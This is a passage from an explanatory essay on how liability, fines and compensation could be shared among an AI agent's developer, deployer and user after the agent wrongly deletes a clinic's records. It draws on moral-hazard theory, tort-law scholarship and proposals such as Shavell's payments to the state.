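In the records case, compensation gets used up as the parties pay it, but most other remedies don't.

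| Remedy | What the developer and user can still owe after the deployer has provided it | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The unpaid part of the $90,000 | The clinic's loss |
| Rebuilding the records | A share of the cost | The number of missing records |
| Explanation or apology | Their own explanations and apologies | What each party did |
| Correcting a lapse | Corrections of their own lapses | The number of lapses |
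| Fine | Their own fines | Each party's conduct and means |
| Loss of a licence | Their own licences | The public's need for the service |

The corrections the clinic needs depend on the deletion rule. In pattern (a), where the agent needed all three signals, correcting any one lapse would prevent a repeat of the accident. In pattern (b), where one signal was enough, correcting only two of the three lapses would leave the next client's records as exposed as before. A regulator should therefore order all three corrections in pattern (b), and might also do so in pattern (a), because a single safeguard can fail.

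A regulator can set each fine according to one party's conduct, but proportionality limits the total when several fines punish the same conduct. If two regulators fine the deployer for the same mistyped retention period, the combined amount should be proportionate to that one mistake. OpenAI was developer, deployer and user in the Medicare breach, so three fines for a single decision about safeguards would punish it for the number of roles it held.

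A limit on the combined penalties for several companies makes sense when those penalties harm other people. If the developer has only $100,000 left and a regulator takes $80,000, the clinic can collect at most $20,000 from the developer, so the clinic should be paid first. Suspending every company that contributed to an accident could also leave other clinics without working software.

### Why dividing the loss can weaken care

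Suppose a developer and a deployer can each spend $30,000 a year on safety checks. If neither firm runs checks, the expected harm to clients is $100,000, and each firm's checks would reduce it by $50,000. Both firms should spend the money, because spending $60,000 prevents $100,000 of expected harm.

Now suppose a court sees only the total harm and charges each firm half of it. The developer's total costs are as follows, and the deployer's are the same with the roles reversed.

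| | Deployer doesn't spend | Deployer spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer doesn't spend** | 50 | 25 |
| **Developer spends 30** | 30 + 25 = 55 | 30 |

Spending 30 on checks would save each firm only 25, whatever the other does, so neither firm runs them. Each then pays 50, although each would pay only 30 if both ran checks. If each firm instead had to pay for all of the harm, its checks would save it 50, so it would spend the 30.

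Dividing the harm unequally doesn't help. If one firm lapses, the harm is 50 and the court can't tell which firm it was. To deter both, the court must charge each firm at least 30 more than it would have charged after no lapse, which comes to 60 and exceeds the harm. Each firm must bear at least 60 per cent of the harm, so the shares of two firms must total at least 120 per cent, and those of three similar firms at least 180 per cent.

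The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). The members of a team choose how much effort to make, nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and a rule divides the team's output among them. Preventing harm is one kind of output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Let x be the output, aᵢ the effort of member *i*, vᵢ the cost of that effort to the member, and sᵢ(x) the member's payment. If the rule changes smoothly with output, the argument has four steps:

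1. The efficient effort is the point where a little more effort adds as much output as it costs, so ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′.
2. A self-interested member stops where a little more effort adds as much to their own payment as it costs, so sᵢ′ × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′.
3. Both equations hold only if sᵢ′ = 1, which means that every member gains or loses the full value of any small change in output.
4. If the payments always add up to the output, the values of sᵢ′ add up to 1, so they can't each be 1 when there are two or more members.

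Border points out that this isn't a complete proof, because the rule might jump, for example by paying a bonus above some threshold. The full proof uses the same reasoning as the two-firm example. Since nobody knows who made too little effort, a fall in output must cost each member enough to deter them, and those losses add up to more than the lost output.

A team can avoid the problem if it doesn't have to distribute exactly what it produces. It can promise each member a fixed payment that more than compensates for their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. If output falls short, someone outside the team has to keep the money the members lose. Holmström gave this role to the principal, who employs the team. In accident law, the state could fill it by charging each firm the whole loss.

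These results assume that people care only about their average gains and losses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that withholding money doesn't generally produce efficient effort if team members dislike risk. Such a team can sometimes reach efficient effort with payments that do add up, using what he called a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result. A court would find it hard to justify sparing one careless company.

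Holmström's theorem is about incentives, and the impossibility result that Triantafyllou and colleagues proved in 2021 is about scores for blame. Neither shows that two firms can each be fully responsible for the same harm. A government could charge each firm the full loss solely because smaller charges wouldn't change their behaviour.

### Charging only careless firms

The theorem applies only when payments don't depend on what each member did. Suppose a court can find out which firms skipped their checks and charges only those firms. If only the developer skipped them, it owes the whole loss of 50. If both firms did, each owes half of 100, which is also 50. Each firm therefore does better to spend 30 on checks, whatever the other does, and the court never collects more than the loss.

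This is a negligence rule, and the argument that it can give several wrongdoers the right incentives goes back to Landes and Posner's *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980). If everyone else takes care, a careless firm pays for all the additional harm, so carelessness costs it more than it saves. Kornhauser and Revesz's *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998) adds a reason why two firms won't both choose to be careless under joint and several liability. Together they would owe more than they saved by skipping precautions, so however the court divided the damages, at least one would be better off taking care.

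The rule has a cost for victims. If everyone takes care and some harm happens anyway, nobody owes compensation for it.

Deterrence also fails if a careful contributor's share of the liability isn't shifted to the careless one. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two firms that dump waste in one landfill, where a negligent firm pays only in proportion to its waste. If the other firm was careful, it owes nothing for its portion, so the victim can't recover that money and the careless firm avoids paying for part of the harm it caused. In the earlier two-firm example, a careless developer that owed only half of the 50 would save money by skipping its checks.

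Giving a share of the fault to an AI agent has the same effect if nobody has to pay that share. The developer would owe 50 minus the agent's share, so it would stop spending 30 on checks once that share exceeded 40 per cent. A jury that regards the agent as the main culprit could therefore give the people who can make it safer less incentive to do so.

Strict liability, which applies without fault, can lead firms to take too little care even when they can pay for the harm. In an example from *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, two firms pollute a river and the harm equals the square of their total emissions. At 10 units each, the harm is 400. If one firm increases its emissions to 15, the harm rises by 225, to 625. If the firms pay in proportion to emissions, as Kornhauser and Revesz assume in their landfill example, that firm's bill rises by only 175, from 200 to 375. The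 other firm pays the remaining 50, although its emissions haven't changed. Charging each firm for all the harm it adds would correct this, but at 10 units each they would owe 300 apiece, or 600 for a loss of 400.

#### The total as a minimum

Overdetermination can keep a negligence rule that uses the but-for test from deterring harm. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* gives an example in which two firms can each spend 49 to keep a chemical out of a river. If one firm pollutes, 70 fish worth 1 each die, and if both do, 100 die. When both pollute, the but-for test makes each firm liable for only the 30 deaths it could have prevented alone. Since 30 is less than 49, a firm that expects the other to pollute will pollute too.

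Each firm would take care if it expected the other to, because care costs 49 and a lone polluter owes 70. The but-for test therefore allows a good outcome, in which both firms take care, and a bad one, in which neither does. The firms' expectations determine which they reach. If careless firms must cover the whole loss between them, the bad outcome is ruled out. Two careless firms would owe 50 each, which is also their Shapley value, so each would rather spend 49 on care. For deterrence, a fixed total is useful as a minimum that careless firms must pay together, provided that careful firms pay nothing.

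#### What evidence is worth paying for

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains that new information should affect what somebody pays or receives if, and only if, it adds to what we already know about the person's conduct. For example, if a lock makes a burglary less likely but doesn't change how much a burglar takes, an insurer should make a burgled customer bear a fixed amount of the loss, as a reason to buy the lock, and cover the rest however large it is.

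The same reasoning supports keeping good records of what AI agents do. A log showing that the deployer typed seven days instead of seven years is useful for deterrence because it helps identify who was careless, which may be hard to tell from the $90,000 loss. Even when the size of a loss is mostly luck, it is a sensible basis for compensation, though a poor one for a fine.

### When money or proof is missing

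Suppose the developer has no money and skips its checks, so it causes 50 of harm whatever the deployer does. The deployer has assets of 70, and both firms are liable without fault. Under several liability, each firm owes compensation for the harm it caused.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's total cost if it spends 30 on checks | 30 | 70, its entire assets |
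| Deployer's total cost if it doesn't | 50 | 70, its entire assets |
| What the deployer has reason to do | Spend | Not bother |
| Resulting harm | 50 | 100 |
| What the victims recover | 0 | 70 |
| What the victims bear | 50 | 30 |

Under joint and several liability, the deployer loses everything whether or not it takes care. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. Several liability prevents more harm in this case, but it leaves the victims with a larger uncompensated loss.

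The ranking depends on how much money the deployer has. With assets of 200, it would spend 30 on checks under either rule, and joint and several liability would also compensate the victims. In this example, a negligence rule would avoid the domino effect because a careful deployer would owe nothing. But Kornhauser and Revesz report that in their more general model, neither way of sharing liability is always better, even under negligence.

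Missing evidence causes a different problem. Suppose a court finds a careless firm careless only 50 per cent of the time, and never blames a careful one. Under several liability, a careless firm expects to pay 25, half its share of 50, so neither firm spends 30 on care.

Joint and several liability can lead one firm to take care when otherwise neither would, because a victim who proves one firm's carelessness can collect everything from it. For a claim of 100 with these odds, Kornhauser and Revesz calculate that each firm expects to pay 37.5 if both are careless and the chances of proof are independent. One firm would then rather spend 30 on care. Once it does, only 50 of harm remains, so the other firm expects to pay 25 and stays careless.

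Even this improvement depends on the evidence against one firm being independent of the evidence against the other. If the same log records both firms' conduct, the victim can prove the case against both or, if the log is missing, against neither. Each careless firm again expects to pay 25, and neither takes care. This problem is probably common in long chains of AI agents, because tracing an error to the developer, the deployer or the user may require the same record. In those cases, presuming carelessness when a company fails to keep or hand over its logs would improve deterrence more than changing how courts divide damages.

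### Too much care, and care by the wrong party

Guttel, Procaccia and Winter show in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care* that shared liability can also lead parties to take too much care. In their example, two factories discharge waste into a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, and contamination would cost 10.

Suppose two factories share a lake, contamination would cause a loss of 10, a filter costs 6, and the factories that contaminate the lake split the loss equally. If contamination occurs only when both discharge waste, as in joint causation, one filter is enough to prevent it. But each factory would rather owe 5 than spend 6, so neither installs one. If either factory's waste is enough, as in overdetermination, keeping the lake clean takes two filters, which cost 12, more than the loss they prevent. But once one factory has installed a filter, the other would owe the whole 10 without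 one, so it installs one too.

Changing how the factories divide the damages can't prevent this waste, because a factory with a filter owes nothing under any division. Guttel and colleagues propose a defence for defendants who skipped a precaution that would have been worthwhile only because someone else had taken excessive care. In pattern (b), the defence could keep three companies from each paying for checks that together cost more than the records are worth.

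When several parties jointly cause a harm, one possible solution is to make a single party pay for all of it. The legal scholar Dillbary describes earlier work that uses this idea to explain why tort law often holds only one or a few conspicuous wrongdoers liable. Those held liable may be the ones who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, but in theory an arbitrary choice, such as the tallest of several bystanders, could work as well.

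This would be an easy way to prevent the loss in pattern (a), where care by any one party would have saved the records. The easiest precaution was probably for the bookkeeper to open the list. But a self-employed bookkeeper may be unable to pay $90,000, and tired people miss things, so a sensible system wouldn't depend on that one check. The bookkeeper could also reasonably object to a rule that treated two equally careless companies as if they had done nothing.

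### Collecting more than the loss

When courts can't observe individual conduct, charging several parties the full loss each may be the only way to give all of them enough reason to take care. The money collected beyond the victim's loss can go to someone else.

#### Payments to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) proposes such a rule for a time when nearly all cars drive themselves. Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, for a total of $50,000. If each must compensate the other, each still bears $25,000, as if there were no liability. Each owner therefore considers only half the cost of an accident when deciding how safe a car to buy and how far to travel.

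Shavell would instead have each owner pay the $25,000 to the state. Each would also bear their own loss, so an accident would cost each owner $50,000. The state would collect $50,000, and the owners' costs would total $100,000 for a $50,000 loss.

| Rule | Cost to each owner | Total cost to both owners |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Each compensates the other | $25,000 | $50,000 |
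| Each pays the state | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Manufacturers could make the payments instead and recover the cost through a charge per mile. In Shavell's model, making manufacturers strictly liable to victims in the usual way would not improve safety. Buyers who had to bear their own losses would already demand safer cars. Liability would give manufacturers a reason to make cars safer, but compensation would remove the buyers' reason to demand them. A fault rule would lead to safe cars, but people would generally not travel the right distance, because careful manufacturers and owners would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened.

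The most obvious objection is that injured people would receive no damages. Shavell answers that they could buy their own insurance, which costs less to run than the courts. This would be hard on anyone who couldn't afford insurance. Both sides would also have a reason to hide accidents, since together they would save the whole $50,000. Shavell thinks electronic records would prevent this for autonomous cars, but he hesitates to recommend the rule for most other accidents.

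Shavell's model assumes that everyone in an accident both causes and suffers harm. The clinic's case is different because the three careless parties damaged somebody else's records. Shavell suggests that ordinary strict liability may work fairly well in such cases if victims have to take care too. His own rule might suit two companies whose purchasing agents damage each other's systems. But unlike evidence of how cars moved, the evidence would often be on the companies' own servers, where they could agree to delete it.

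#### Total liability

*Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2007) covers cases where an authority can measure total harm but not each party's contribution. The authority sets a target equal to the efficient amount of harm and makes each participant liable for all harm above it.

In their example, two factories each put 150 units of pollution into a river and three others put in 100 each, for a total of 600 against a target of 500. If nothing changed, each factory would owe 100, the full excess, so the authority would collect 500. Because every factory would save the full value of any reduction it made, the factories cut their total pollution to 500 and nobody pays.

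Cooter and Porat accept that the rule may seem unfair because it threatens people with liability for harm that others cause. They reply that nobody has to carry out the threat if everyone behaves rationally and the authority makes no mistakes. That reply is less convincing for accidents involving AI, because companies do make mistakes. In the two-firm example, a deployer that had spent 30 on checks would owe 50 for the developer's lapse. An insolvent participant, which has little reason to take care, would also increase what everyone else owed.

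The authority can also set the wrong target. If it chose 400 when the efficient amount was 500, five factories that each polluted at the efficient level of 100 would each owe 100. They could save 500 together by agreeing to cut pollution to 400, even if the last cuts cost more than they were worth. The authority could search for the right target by starting high and lowering it each year until firms began to pay instead of improving. This is easier for steady pollution than for rare disasters, where a year without an accident is weak evidence of how careful anyone was.

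Making everyone liable for all the harm, including the part that isn't worth preventing, would drive firms out of the market. Five careful factories that each cause 100 of harm would each owe 500. If they were liable only for harm above a target level, they would owe nothing, but slightly too many factories would then enter the market because none would pay for the 100 of harm it still causes. Cooter and Porat would correct that with a tax of 100 on each factory.

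Their rule also requires a fairly small number of participants. A platform with six agent providers might qualify if its operator could count wrongly deleted files without tracing each one to a provider, but an AI model with millions of users would have too many participants.

#### Punitive damages

Higher damages can also make up for cases where firms escape liability. If victims can prove a firm's carelessness only half the time, doubling the damages means the firm pays 50 on average for 50 of harm, which is enough to make it spend 30 on checks. The jury based Tesla's punitive damages on its view of the company's conduct, not on a calculation of this kind.

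The wrong damages multiple leads to waste. If victims can actually prove carelessness 80 per cent of the time, a firm facing doubled damages expects to pay 80 for 50 of harm. It would then spend up to 80 to prevent that harm, and it might also leave the market. Suppose strict liability applies and a small developer's product is worth 60 more to its customers than it costs to make, but causes 50 of unpreventable harm. The developer would withdraw the product if it expected to pay 80, even though the product does more good than harm.

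Punitive damages usually go to the victim, which can weaken the victim's reasons to prevent harm. Cooter and Porat note that victims who receive no compensation bear the full loss from their own carelessness, so payments to the state don't create this problem. A court could separate compensation from deterrence by giving the clinic its $90,000 and sending any extra money to the state. The clinic would be fully compensated, and the penalty would not depend on how much it had lost.

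### Insurance, funds and a first payer

A victim shouldn't have to wait for compensation while several companies argue about their shares of responsibility. Three arrangements could compensate the clinic before those shares are settled.

| Arrangement | Who pays the clinic first | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own insurance | Its insurer | Pays even if nobody can trace the cause | Protects only clients who can afford cover |
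| A compensation fund | The fund, from a levy on companies | Covers everyone, even when a company is insolvent | A flat levy gives companies little reason to take care |
| One first payer with recourse | For example, the deployer, which then claims from others at fault | Keeps the cost on careless parties if somebody can prove fault | The first payer bears whatever it can't recover |

A flat levy can compensate victims, but it gives each company little financial reason to reduce its risk. Suppose 1,000 companies run filing agents, which together cause ten losses of $90,000 a year. A levy of $900 per company covers these losses. A company that halves its own risk prevents an average of $450 in losses a year, but lowers its levy by only 45 cents. If the levy depended on each company's risk, the company would save the full $450. Insurance premiums can work the same way when insurers can observe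 the risk, as Shavell expects they will for autonomous cars.

Workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work without a finding of fault, is a precedent for a no-fault scheme for AI harm. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* uses it as a model for crashes of automated cars and argues that, despite its flaws, few people want to return to lawsuits for workplace injuries. A no-fault scheme could make manufacturers' costs more predictable and give courts time to develop rules. But deciding what an AI fund should cover would be harder, because a chatbot's bad recommendation is harder to identify as an accident than a car crash is.

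A first-payer rule can deter carelessness when the firms can identify who was careless. If the deployer took care and the developer didn't, the deployer pays the clients 50 and recovers 50 from the developer, which would rather have spent 30 on checks. But if the deployer can prove the developer's fault only half the time, the developer expects to pay 25 and skips the checks. The rule then still protects victims, but it doesn't deter the developer.

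The deployer is often a better choice than the bookkeeper or the developer to pay the victim first, because it knows the client, sets the agent's permissions, and can require the developer to carry insurance and keep logs. A small deployer would need its own insurance. The joint and several liability proposed in the study of mock jurors is a looser version of this arrangement, because the victim chooses who pays first.

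All three arrangements could let a company pay compensation without explaining what it did. An insurer or fund that has paid $90,000 may have little reason to find out why the agent erased the records, particularly if an investigation would cost more than it could recover. The clinic should therefore still be able to demand an explanation from each contributor after accepting a fast payment, and companies should have to report the accident and preserve their logs whether or not anybody sues.

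### Matching remedies to models

All of these remedies are hardest to apply to untraceable chains, in which investigators know that a group of companies and agents was involved but can't establish which of them contributed to the harm. No model of responsibility can supply the missing facts. A fund or a first payer can still compensate the victim, but it should not present the payment as a finding of responsibility. Payments to the state and total liability need a separate justification based on deterrence, so they are not in the table.

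| Model | Joint causation | Overdetermination | Untraceable chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares that total one | Each party pays its share; a duty to cover an insolvent party's share needs a separate reason, such as protecting the victim | The same, even though no party passes the but-for test | Shares based on the probability that each party caused the harm, or a fund with a risk-based levy |
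| Full responsibility for each wrongdoer (Zimmerman) | Joint and several liability with contribution claims; separate penalties for each party's conduct | The same | Insurance, a fund or a first payer, with penalties only for carelessness that investigators can prove |
| Responsibility according to causal contribution (Kaiserman) | Each party pays in proportion to its contribution; insurance or a fund covers any remainder | Each party is liable for the whole loss, which the victim collects once | Insurance or a fund, because nobody can measure the contributions |
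| Answerability for harm that a person had a duty to guard against (Kiener) | An explanation from every contributor with such a duty; compensation needs a separate rule | The same | A duty to preserve and disclose logs, so that victims can find out who owes them an explanation |
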